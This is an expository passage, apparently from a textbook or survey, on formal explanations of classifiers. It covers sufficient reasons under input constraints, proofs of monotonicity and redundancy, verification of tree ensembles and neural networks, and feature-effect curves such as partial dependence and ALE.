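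Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, show how to find the shorter reasons with existing programs. To explain an approval, we replace the classifier with

constraint → classifier,

which approves every impossible applicant and leaves the other decisions unchanged. The ordinary sufficient reasons of this new classifier are the reasons we want. It may seem more natural to reject impossible applicants, but this makes the reasons longer. For the applicant with all four features, {x1, x2} would no longer be sufficient, because someone with income, history and a guarantor but no collateral would count as a rejection. Both reasons would then need three features.

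Some constraints come from the way developers encode the data. If twelve yes/no features stand for the months of the year, only 12 of their 4,096 combinations can occur.

### Reasons the classifier never uses

Constraints can also produce reasons based on features the classifier ignores. Suppose another lender approves everyone with collateral and considers nothing else. If every applicant with a guarantor must also have collateral, having a guarantor is a sufficient reason for approval.

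Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous and show that their number can grow exponentially. In one of their constructions, the classifier reads a single feature, and a constraint makes this feature "yes" exactly when at least a set number of the other features are "yes". With 21 features in total and a minimum of ten, an input with "yes" everywhere has 184,757 minimal sufficient reasons, and only one of them consists of the feature that the classifier reads.

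They solve this by discarding a reason if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. Collateral covers eight of the 12 possible applicants and a guarantor covers only four of those eight, so only collateral remains. This comparison is computationally hard. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, but checking whether a sufficient reason is kept after the comparison is complete for Π2P, which is Σ2P with "yes" and "no" answers exchanged.

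### Learning the range from data

Analysts do not always know the constraints. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract rules from a dataset and use them to shorten sufficient reasons and make contrastive ones more accurate. Their method also reports which rules an explanation relies on so that people can check them, because a rule without exceptions in the data may have exceptions elsewhere. If someone with income and a guarantor but no history or collateral did apply, the lender would reject them, so "income and a guarantor" would not guarantee approval.

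A simpler method checks a reason only against the rows of a dataset. Cooper and Amgoud show that this takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, whatever the classifier. However, the reasons can contradict each other. In their example, a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) proves that no sample-based method can always provide a reason while keeping every reason minimal and ruling out such contradictions.

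Probabilistic explanations need a distribution over inputs, but not a sharp limit between possible and impossible ones. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes empirical distributions, which use the frequencies in a dataset, from independent ones, which multiply the probabilities of the individual feature values. If half of all applicants have collateral and a quarter have a guarantor, an independent distribution assigns a probability of one in eight to having a guarantor but no collateral, even if that combination never occurs.

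### The cost of excluding unrealistic inputs

For images, nobody can write down a short list of constraints that separates realistic inputs from all others, so the analyst needs a second model π that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for the rest. D is then the set of inputs y with π(y) = 1.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier within D is at least as hard as explaining the filter by itself. Their example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. Finding a minimal sufficient reason for the tree takes polynomial time over all inputs. If the inputs are restricted to images of either digit, recognising those images may require a neural network, and the task is then NP-hard. The table gives their results for three questions.

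| Question | Tree, all inputs | Tree, network as filter | Linear model, all inputs | Linear model, network as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the class? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete | P | Σ2P-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input alter the class? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

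The filter can also be a decision tree or a linear model. If the classifier and the filter are both trees, we can attach a copy of one to each leaf of the other to get a single tree of manageable size, which we can analyse as usual. Linear models don't combine like this, and Amir and colleagues prove that the question about k changes is NP-complete even when both models are linear. One linear test can keep a weighted sum from exceeding a target and the other can keep it from falling short, so together they can encode the hard problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total.

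In the lending example, the constraint x3 − x4 ≥ 0 and the lender's point system are both linear, but Gorji and Rubin's rule combining them is not. The combined rule approves an applicant with income, history and collateral, and also the impossible applicant with only a guarantor. It rejects an applicant with only income, and one with everything except income. Each feature occurs once in the two approvals and once in the two rejections, so any point system gives both pairs the same total. But the two approvals must total at least twice the approval threshold and the two rejections must total less, so no point system can express the combined rule.

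These are worst-case results, and a particular filter may be easy to handle, but it may still be inaccurate. Amir and colleagues note that detecting unrealistic inputs can be harder than the original classification, and a proof does not cover realistic inputs that the filter wrongly excludes.

### Inputs near this one

Restricting D to inputs within a chosen distance of x avoids the need for a filter. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows how to find a minimal sufficient reason within this range using any reliable program that searches for adversarial examples. These are nearby inputs that the classifier assigns to a different class from x. We start with all features fixed and free them one at a time. After freeing each feature, we search for an adversarial example among the inputs that agree with x on the features still fixed. If the program finds one, we fix the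 feature again, and otherwise we leave it free. This takes one search per feature.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes the method as giving up global validity to handle larger networks. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), researchers can compute optimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units, but explanations for larger networks, while correct, may still include unnecessary features.

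The sufficient reasons can depend on the chosen distance. For the applicant with all four features, income is a sufficient reason if at most one feature changes. If two can change, the reasons are the same as for all 16 combinations. At a small enough distance no change alters the class, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. Nearby inputs are not always realistic either, since one of this applicant's four neighbours has a guarantor without collateral. An explanation should therefore include the distance. An applicant who hears only that income was enough might give up the guarantor, later lose the credit history, and be surprised by a rejection.

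## Proving how a feature behaves across all inputs

After choosing the features and the range of inputs, an analyst can try to prove that a feature behaves in a certain way for every input in that range. Some regulations require this. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives the example of credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. A single exception breaks the rule, so testing the classifier on a sample of applicants cannot show that it complies.

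### Redundant, mandatory and monotone features

A feature is redundant if its value never changes the class, and the classifier is monotone in a feature if raising it never turns an approval into a rejection. A yes/no feature is mandatory for a class c if every input in the class has it, and forbidden if no input in the class has it:

mandatory: xi = 1 for every input x with f(x) = c,

forbidden: xi = 0 for every input x with f(x) = c.

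The table applies these definitions to the lender that approves if x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)). The last column describes an applicant for whom changing the feature alone changes the outcome, which proves that the feature is not redundant.

| Feature | Mandatory for approval | Redundant | Monotone | The feature decides for an applicant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (x1) | Yes | No | Yes | a long history |
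| Credit history (x2) | No | No | Yes | income only |
| Collateral (x3) | No | No | Yes | income and a guarantor |
| Guarantor (x4) | No | No | Yes | income and collateral |

No feature is forbidden for approval, and none is mandatory or forbidden for rejection. Audemard and colleagues extend the definitions to combinations of values. For example, lacking both a long history and collateral is forbidden for approval, whatever else the applicant has.

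The definition of redundancy also applies to one class at a time. With two classes this makes no difference, because an applicant who isn't approved is rejected. If the lender could also refer applicants to a loan officer, a feature might never affect who is approved but still affect whether other applicants are rejected or referred.

### Why a weight is not enough

Like the landline in the lender's point system, a feature of a linear classifier can have a positive weight and still be redundant. Suppose the classifier approves if

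4x1 + 4x2 + x3 ≥ 4.

The first two features together contribute 0, 4 or 8 points. Adding x3 turns these totals into 1, 5 or 9, and none of them crosses the threshold, so x3 is redundant. If the threshold were 5, x3 would decide the outcome for everyone with exactly one of the other two features. In general, a yes/no feature with positive weight w matters exactly when the other features can reach a total t just below the threshold T:

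T − w ≤ t < T.

Checking whether a feature can ever change the decision of a classifier that adds up weights is a version of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to an exact target. Bassan and colleagues prove this by turning any subset-sum problem into a question about whether a feature is redundant. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 12. Three features get these weights, a fourth gets a weight of 0.5, and the classifier approves if the weights of the features present total at least 12.25. The fourth feature changes the decision only when the others total at least 11.75 but less than 12.25. Their weights are whole numbers, so they must total exactly 12, which they can because 3 + 9 = 12. If the target is 11 and the threshold 11.25, the fourth feature is redundant because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 11.

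Deciding whether a feature is redundant is therefore coNP-complete for linear classifiers. But, as with counting approvals, it is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, because we can list the totals the other features can reach and check whether any lies in the critical range.

In a linear classifier, it is much easier to decide whether a feature is mandatory for approval. We remove the feature, give the applicant every other feature with a positive weight, and check whether the total reaches the threshold. Under the lender's point system, an applicant without income gets at most four of the five points required, so income is mandatory. Monotonicity is easy to decide if the weight is positive, because raising the feature can only raise the total. A negative weight does not rule out monotonicity, because the feature may be redundant, and checking for redundancy again involves the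 subset-sum problem.

### The set of features that matter

A set of features is globally sufficient if any two inputs that agree on it have the same class. Bassan and colleagues prove that every classifier has exactly one minimal globally sufficient set. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and take any two inputs x and z that agree on the features S and T share. We can build an input y that agrees with x on S and with z on T. It has the same class as x because S is sufficient, and the same class as z because T is sufficient. So x and z have the same class, and the shared features are sufficient by themselves. If S and T were two different minimal sets, their overlap would be a smaller sufficient set, so neither would be minimal.

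A single prediction can have many minimal explanations. Suppose a classifier reads 30 yes/no features and approves an applicant if at least 15 are "yes". An applicant with "yes" for all 30 has about 155 million minimal sufficient reasons, one for each choice of 15 features. The classifier's only globally sufficient reason is the full set of 30.

To find the minimal set, we start with all the features and go through them one at a time, deleting a feature if the rest are still globally sufficient. If the lender also records landlines, this procedure deletes the landline and keeps the other four features. The order doesn't matter, because there is only one minimal set.

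The features that remain are exactly those that are not redundant. This is because two inputs that agree on all of these features differ only in redundant ones, so turning one input into the other, one feature at a time, never changes the class.

These arguments assume that all combinations of feature values are possible. Otherwise, the mixed input y or one of the intermediate steps may be impossible. Suppose one feature records whether an applicant earns more than €24,000 a year, and another whether the same income exceeds €2,000 a month. The two always agree, so if the lender's decision depends only on whether income exceeds this threshold, either feature is sufficient and there are two minimal sets. Each feature also counts as redundant, since neither can change without the other, but we cannot delete both. When some combinations are impossible, an analyst should recheck the remaining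 set after each deletion instead of removing all redundant features at once.

Bassan and colleagues also define a much stronger property, global necessity, which a feature has if changing it changes the class of every input. All features in the parity classifier are globally necessary. The lender's income feature is mandatory for approval but not globally necessary, because an applicant with no other feature is rejected with or without income.

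### Comparing the leaves of a tree

For a decision tree, we can answer these questions by comparing each approving leaf with each rejecting leaf. Two paths conflict on a feature if one requires "yes" and the other "no". To check whether a set S is globally sufficient, Bassan and colleagues look for an approving path and a rejecting path that do not conflict on any feature in S. Such a pair means that two inputs can agree on S and still get different classes, so S is sufficient exactly when no such pair exists.

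To check whether a feature is redundant, we let S contain all the other features, so we look for a pair of paths that conflict on this feature alone. The lender's tree has two approving leaves and three rejecting ones. The table shows the features on which each pair conflicts.

| Approving path | Rejected: no income | Rejected: income, no history, no collateral | Rejected: income, no history, collateral, no guarantor |
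|---|---|---|---|
| Income, history | Income | History | History |
| Income, no history, collateral, guarantor | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |

Each pair of paths conflicts on only one feature, and every feature appears in the table, so no feature is redundant. In each conflict, the approving path has the "yes", so the classifier is monotone in all four features. Income is mandatory for approval because both approving paths require it.

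A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000 pairs to compare. The method also works for numeric features. Each path restricts such a feature to an interval, and two paths conflict if their intervals for the same feature do not overlap.

### Monotonicity in tree ensembles

An input to an ensemble of 100 trees reaches one leaf in each tree, and there can be far too many combinations of leaves to compare in pairs. Analysts instead use a verifier, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that there are none. Monotonicity compares two inputs, so the analyst writes the classifier into the query twice, once with input x and once with input y, and asks for a solution to

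xj = yj for every feature j other than i, xi < yi, and f(x) > f(y).

Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the classifier is monotone in feature i.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applied this method to classifiers that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The classifiers use four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (such as a riverbank), slope, and peak ground acceleration. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk, but a boosted ensemble of 100 trees with 82.5% accuracy broke this rule. In less than a second, the verifier found a case in which raising the acceleration from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15.

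Kumar then trained an ensemble under monotonicity constraints, which reduced the accuracy to 69.3%. The verifier took 480 seconds to prove that this ensemble had no counterexample. Kumar got the same result in 0.6 seconds by checking each of the 100 trees separately. This works because the score is the sum of the trees' outputs, so if no tree's output falls as the acceleration rises, the score cannot fall either.

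The shortcut can prove that an ensemble is monotone but can't prove that it isn't. Suppose one tree's output falls by 0.4 when a feature passes some value, and another's rises by 1. The first tree fails its check, but their combined output still rises by 0.6. We should expect such offsets in boosting, which adds trees to correct the errors of earlier ones. If any tree fails, the analyst has to run the direct query on the whole ensemble.

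Additive models have the same problem if they include terms for pairs of features. If a feature appears in only one term, the score falls whenever that term falls, because no other term changes. Kumar classed an additive model as non-monotone because its curve for acceleration had 272 segments that broke the rule. However, the model also had terms for pairs of features, which could have offset these falls. Better evidence comes from a test that varied acceleration while holding the other features fixed, in which the unconstrained additive models broke the rule in 116 of 120 profiles.

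All these results concern the score. A proof also applies to the class, because the class depends only on whether the score is above zero. A counterexample may not apply to the class, since a fall of 0.15 changes the class only if it takes the score from above zero to zero or below.

### What sampling can miss

Kumar also tested rules about forbidden combinations, including one that a classifier should never predict sliding at a site more than 2.5 km from a free face if the acceleration is below 0.35 g. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained ensemble on a grid with 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion points, which took 184 seconds and found no violation. The verifier found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay at slopes below 0.05%, in a strip 5 metres wide, which is narrower than the grid's spacing of about 17 metres between distances.

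Random sampling would probably have missed the violations too, because the strip makes up less than a millionth of the range of inputs. If a million random inputs contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about three millionths of the range. Kumar's ensemble is within that limit and still breaks the rule. Such a small exception may never affect a real site, but showing that there are no exceptions requires a proof.

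A model proven to be monotone can still break rules of this kind, because monotonicity restricts the direction in which the score moves but not how high it is at a given depth. One rule forbade predicting sliding where groundwater was deeper than 5 metres, but Kumar's monotone ensemble predicted it at a site with groundwater 5.014 metres deep. An additive model with constraints on all four features satisfied every other rule but broke this one at 5.003 metres, where it predicted a 50.3% probability of sliding.

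A proof also depends on how the analyst sets up the query. Kumar's inputs covered accelerations from 0.33 g to 0.57 g, so the proofs do not cover stronger shaking. The ensembles calculate with rounded 32-bit numbers, while the verifier uses exact arithmetic. Kumar therefore rounded the query's thresholds in the same way and ran every counterexample through the original classifier.

### Neural networks

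Checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is coNP-complete, as Wurm proves and earlier work had already shown. Certifying robustness, which means proving that no input in a given region changes the class, is also coNP-complete. Wurm's proof starts with a network g built from a logical formula. If the formula has no solution, g outputs zero everywhere, and otherwise its output reaches 1 for some input. Adding a feature t between 0 and 1 gives the network

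max(0, g(z) − t).

If g is zero everywhere, the output stays at zero as t rises. If g(z) is positive for some input z, raising t from 0 to g(z) lowers the output to zero. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding whether that is the case is coNP-complete.

Programs that certify robustness can therefore also check monotonicity once the analyst has set up the two copies of the network. The equivalence concerns the worst case, so the two checks may take different amounts of time on a particular network.

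Checking whether input features are redundant in a ReLU network is equally hard for the outputs and for the predicted class. Wurm expects most trained networks to fail an exact test of whether some private features leave the outputs unchanged. If these features correlate with anything else in the training data, they will usually have some effect, even if it is too small to matter. Networks are likely to fail the same test for the predicted class, since a tiny effect can change the class of an input that is close enough to the decision boundary.

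Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, checked an industrial network that detects new wildfires in infrared images taken from the air. Its confidence should not fall when the fire signal becomes stronger. Each query used one background image and one fire pattern, and varied only the strength s of the fire:

image = background + s × pattern, with s between 1 and 2.

The verifier searched for a strength at which the confidence was lower than at s = 1. It answered all 2,011 queries, each within five minutes. It proved that no such strength existed in 1,134 cases and found one in the other 877.

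The 877 counterexamples show that the network's confidence is not monotone in the strength of the fire. The network might still detect these fires, since its confidence may stay above the alarm threshold. The 1,134 proofs do not establish monotonicity even for their own images, because they compare each strength only with s = 1. An image would still pass if the confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fell to 0.7. The proofs also do not cover other backgrounds or fire patterns.

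Refaeli and colleagues also asked whether the network would always detect a fire whose position, blur and strength varied together. Most of these queries were still unanswered after four hours.

### Glitches

Many features should not have a monotone effect. For example, both a very low and a very high body temperature can indicate danger. A monotonicity check on such a feature will find counterexamples that are not errors. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks instead for abrupt reversals, called glitches. Its example is an admissions model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

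A glitch in feature i consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in that feature, with its value rising from x⁻ to x to x⁺. For a two-class classifier, the condition is

f(x⁻) = f(x⁺) ≠ f(x),

where x⁻ and x⁺ are no further apart than a small chosen distance. For a score, the size of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between x⁻ and x⁺. If the score falls by 0.3 and then rises by 0.2 while the feature increases by 0.01, the size is 0.2/0.01 = 20.

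A monotone classifier has no glitches because its output never reverses direction. A classifier that is not monotone can also be free of glitches, for example if its score falls steadily as the feature rises.

Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in a tree ensemble that estimates whether a breast tumour is malignant. One of its features is the number of indentations in the cells' outlines. More indentations usually suggest cancer, but within a narrow range of this feature, the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

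Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, even if the trees have a depth of only 4. Chandra and colleagues wrote a search program that could still handle most ensembles they tried, with up to 1,000 trees and hundreds of features, in about an hour and a half. It found glitches in almost all the models they examined.

Chandra and colleagues found some glitches where the labels in the training data also reversed, so the classifier may have learned a real pattern rather than made an error. Someone who knows the subject has to judge each case, as the oncologists did.

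## Drawing a feature's effect as a curve

A proof of monotonicity shows the direction of a feature's effect but not its size or shape. To see those, analysts plot the classifier's output against the feature's value. In linear and additive models, one curve per feature describes the effect exactly. In most other classifiers, the effect depends on the other features, so a single curve has to be an average, which may not match any particular input.

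### Curves that belong to the model

Logistic regression computes a score s = b + w1x1 + … + wmxm and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The score equals the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Raising feature j by one unit always adds wj to the log-odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. With a weight of 1, one more unit raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98. In both cases the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7.

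With a threshold of 0.5, one more unit of the feature raises an applicant's probability of approval from 0.45 to 0.69 and turns a rejection into an approval, but an applicant at 0.20 rises to 0.40 and is still rejected. The feature's curve is a straight line for the log-odds, S-shaped for the probability and a step for the class. Only the straight line has the same slope for every applicant, so an analyst should state which output a curve describes.

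An additive model replaces the straight lines with curves:

log-odds = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fm(xm).

If the curve for age is at 0.3 for 30-year-olds and at 0.8 for 50-year-olds, being 50 rather than 30 adds 0.5 to the log-odds, whatever the other features are. The heights are arbitrary, because we can raise one curve by 1 and lower another by 1 without changing any prediction. Developers usually shift each curve so it averages zero over the data, which makes b the average log-odds.

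### Curves in models with interactions

Many additive models also include terms for pairs of features, and then even the shapes of the curves are no longer unique. *SCAN* (2026) gives an example in which two formulas describe the same function:

x1 + x2 + x1x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1(x2 + 2).

The curve for x1 rises in the first formula and falls in the second, so someone who looked only at the curves would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

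The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition removes this freedom. If the features are independent, it requires every term to average to zero over each of its features while the others stay fixed. An interaction term then contains only what the single-feature curves cannot express. If x1 and x2 both average zero, the first formula meets this condition but the second does not, because x1(x2 + 2) averages to 2x1 over x2, which belongs in the curve for x1.

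The result depends on the distribution of the inputs. If both features average 1 instead of zero, the interaction term becomes (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), and the curve for x1 has a slope of 2 instead of 1. Both slopes are correct, since each is the average effect of x1 over a different population.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, compute the decomposition for models built from trees, where each interaction term is a table of numbers. They subtract each row's average from the cells in that row and add it to the curve for the row's feature, then do the same for the columns. If the cells have unequal weights, they repeat this until all averages are zero. Finally, they move the average of each curve into the constant b.

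For x1 AND x2, with all four inputs equally likely, the table contains a 1 where both features are "yes" and zeros elsewhere. The rows average 0 and 0.5, and after we subtract these, the columns average −0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting the column averages leaves an interaction table with 0.25 where the features agree and −0.25 where they differ. The curve for each feature rises by 0.5, and the constant is 0.25. For x1 OR x2, the curves are the same, the constant is 0.75 and the interaction table has the opposite signs. Both interaction tables are shifted and scaled versions of XOR ("exactly one of the two").

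This correction can change how real models are interpreted. In a model of Californian house prices, the uncorrected interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and the correction removed this error. Lengerich and colleagues also built a model to imitate COMPAS, a risk score that guides bail decisions in the United States. The strength of its feature effects varied considerably with the distribution they used for the correction.

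When features depend on each other, each term must instead be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. According to *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), this still gives a unique decomposition if the distribution meets mild conditions. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, derive an explicit formula for features with finitely many values and prove uniqueness when every combination of values can occur. Without that assumption, uniqueness can fail. The yearly and monthly income features from the earlier example always agree, so we can move any effect from one curve to the other.

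Whether features interact can depend on the scale of the vertical axis. Lengerich and colleagues point out that x1x2 contains an interaction but its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, does not. Similarly, a classifier that is additive in the log-odds generally has interactions in the probability.

### Averaging over the other features

Tree ensembles and neural networks have no built-in curves, but we can calculate some by running the classifier on changed inputs. The partial dependence of the output on feature j is

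PDj(a) = average of f(x[j=a]) over the inputs x.

To estimate the partial dependence curve, we choose a grid of values for feature j, preferably quantiles of the data. For each grid value a, we set feature j to a in every row of a dataset, run the classifier on all the rows and average the outputs. If we draw a separate line for each row instead of averaging, we get individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves.

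For the lender who approves if x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)), partial dependence is a share of approvals. The table assumes that all 16 applicants are equally likely.

| Feature | Share approved if "no" | Share approved if "yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (x1) | 0 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Credit history (x2) | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| Collateral (x3) | 2/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Guarantor (x4) | 2/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

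Each numerator in the last column is the number of boundary pairs for that feature, out of eight pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. The difference equals this fraction because the lender is monotone in every feature. In general, the difference equals the share of pairs in which "yes" turns a rejection into an approval, minus the share in which it turns an approval into a rejection.

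In a partial dependence curve, gains for some applicants can cancel out losses for others. Suppose a classifier approves an applicant if x1 XOR x2, and x2 is 1 for half the applicants. Changing x1 always changes the class, but half the applicants gain approval and the other half lose it. The partial dependence is 1/2 for both values of x1, so the curve is flat, just as it would be for a redundant feature. The ICE curves show the difference, because half of them rise from 0 to 1 and the rest fall from 1 to 0. Cancellation can also be partial, so that the curve rises everywhere even though the output falls for some applicants. A rising curve therefore does not show that the classifier is monotone.

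Comparing two measures of importance can reveal such cancellations without a plot. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) distinguishes a feature's main effect, which leaves out interactions, from its total effect, which includes them. With independent features, the standard main effect is the variance of the averaged curve. The standard total effect is the variance of the output when only this feature varies, averaged over the values of the others. For x1 in the XOR classifier, the main effect is 0 and the total effect is 1/4. A large gap means the averaged curve misses most of the feature's effect.

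### Rows that cannot exist

Partial dependence combines each grid value with every row, including rows where that value could not occur. Suppose again that every applicant with a guarantor also has collateral, so only 12 of the 16 applicants are possible. Collateral is then redundant, but its partial dependence still rises from 3/12 to 4/12. The entire rise comes from one row, where setting collateral to "no" creates an impossible applicant whom the lender would reject.

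With numeric features, the classifier has to extrapolate. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to 200 points generated close to the line x1 = x2, with x1 + x2² as the true output. The partial dependence curve for x1 was much too high at x1 = 0.2 because it included the tree's outputs for small x1 and large x2, where there were no data and the tree's values were far too high. In a similar test with neural networks on 50 generated datasets, many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

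An alternative is to average only over rows in which the feature already has a value close to a. This avoids impossible rows but mixes in the effects of other features. The lender who looks only at collateral approves all possible applicants with a guarantor and half of those without one, so the guarantor would appear to matter.

Apley's accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems by averaging small changes in the output instead of the output itself. The steps are:

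1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with edges z0, z1, …, zK, so that each interval contains about the same number of rows.
2. For every row in interval k, compute f(x[j=zk]) − f(x[j=zk−1]), which is the change in output from the lower edge to the upper edge.
3. Average these changes over the rows in the interval, and call the result Δk.
4. Add up the averages from the left, so that the curve at zk is Δ1 + … + Δk.
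5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

Each row's value for the feature changes only to the edges of its own interval, so the row stays close to a real input. The other features keep their values, so their separate contributions cancel in the subtraction. In the example with the output x1 + x2², each difference for x1 is zk − zk−1 whatever x2 is, and the sum is the correct straight line. For the tree and the neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the true effects.

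ALE also needs fewer runs of the classifier. It takes two runs per row, while partial dependence takes one per row for each grid value. Apley compared the two on census data about 30,162 people, using a boosted tree ensemble that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. An ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. The curves were nearly identical, so avoiding extrapolation made little difference there.

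ALE does not help with yes/no features, because the smallest possible step is the whole range. In the lending example, it gives collateral the same false effect of 1/12. An ALE curve is also still an average. If the output is x1x2 and the features are standard normal with correlation r, the partial dependence on x1 is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is the parabola r(x1² − 1). Apley considers it unclear which is more meaningful, and warns against interpreting either without also considering the interaction.

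Plots of the interaction alone are also easy to misread. In the census model, the ALE interaction term for 75-year-olds fell by 0.5 as weekly working hours rose from 35 to 80. But when Apley added the curve for working hours, the log-odds rose by about 0.6, so longer hours increased the predicted chance of a high income for this group.

### One curve per region

If the individual curves have different shapes, we can divide the inputs into regions and draw one averaged curve in each. For x1 XOR x2, the line for x1 rises in the region x2 = 0 and falls in the region x2 = 1, and both lines are exact.

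Regional methods find such divisions automatically. They first subtract from each ICE curve its own average, so that only differences in shape remain. The heterogeneity of a region is the typical distance between these centred curves and their mean:

H = square root of the average of (centred curve − mean curve)².

In the XOR example, the centred curves run from −1/2 to 1/2 or from 1/2 to −1/2, and their mean is zero, so H is 1/2. Splitting on x2 reduces H to zero. The algorithm tries splits on all the other features, keeps the one that reduces H most and repeats this within each part. It stops when the best split reduces H too little or when the tree of splits reaches a depth limit.

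*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses such regions to build a new model with several curves per feature. On bicycle rental data, the effect of the hour splits into two curves. Rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, and have one broad peak around midday on other days. A single curve would average the two patterns. In a study with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heat maps of pairwise interactions.

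Regions can also keep impossible inputs out of the average. Among applicants without a guarantor, both values of collateral are possible, and the curve for collateral is correctly flat. Applicants with a guarantor always have collateral, so there is no curve to draw for them.

Searching for one split at a time can miss splits that only help in combination. Suppose a classifier approves if an odd number of three features, x1, x2 and x3, are "yes". Splitting the curves for x1 on either x2 or x3 leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves in both parts. Neither split reduces H, so the algorithm stops with a flat curve, although splitting on both features would make every curve exact. A high H after the last split is therefore a sign that the regional curves are still averages of different effects.

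### Errors from limited data

All these curves are estimates from a limited number of rows. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare them with the curve one would get from the true relationship behind the data. They divide the error into four parts:

- Model bias is the systematic difference between the fitted models and the true relationship.
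- Model variance comes from the fact that another training set would have produced another model.
- Estimation bias is a systematic error in calculating the curve, for example because ALE intervals are wide or empty.
- Estimation variance comes from the particular rows over which the analyst averages.

The estimation variance of partial dependence is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of rows. For ALE, it depends on the number of rows per interval, so it is roughly proportional to K/n, where K is the number of intervals. If the feature has no interactions in the model, all centred ICE curves coincide, so centred partial dependence has none of this variance.

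Analysts disagree about whether to calculate curves on the training data or on data the model has not seen. Heiß and colleagues compared these options using three known formulas as the true relationships. They fitted additive models with pairwise interactions and boosted tree ensembles to 1,250 or 10,000 rows, and repeated each combination 30 times. They chose good settings for some models and deliberately overfitted others. They calculated the curves on all the training data, on a held-out fifth of the data, and by cross-validation. In cross-validation, they fitted five models, each on four fifths of the data, calculated each model's curve on the remaining fifth and averaged the five curves.

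Using the training data to estimate the curve caused no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models. The smaller number of held-out rows mattered more, especially for ALE. The table gives the variance for one feature in overfitted tree ensembles with 1,250 rows.

| Rows used for the curve | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | 0.226 | 0.101 |
| Held-out fifth | 0.242 | 0.602 |
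| Cross-validation | 0.129 | 0.099 |

Heiß and colleagues conclude that the training data are usually a safe choice and that cross-validation is promising for models that may overfit. The experiments covered only a few features, two model families and numeric outputs, so the results apply more directly to a classifier's scores than to its predicted classes.

The recommendation also depends on the purpose of the curve. All four errors matter if the curve is meant to show the true relationship. But a regulator examining a bank's classifier wants to know what that classifier does, including its mistakes, so only the two estimation errors matter. Cross-validation is unsuitable for this purpose because it averages the curves of five other models. The regulator should compute the curve from the bank's own classifier, using as many realistic rows as possible.

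Even a curve that describes the classifier perfectly doesn't establish what causes the outcome. Zhu and Apley give the example of a model that predicts scurvy from citrus consumption. The model would show a strong effect, but boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling destroys vitamin C.

### What a single number leaves out

Feature attribution methods give each feature one number for a given input, not a curve. Two common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. People often take a positive number to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a number near zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter.

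Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses when the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the output for x minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

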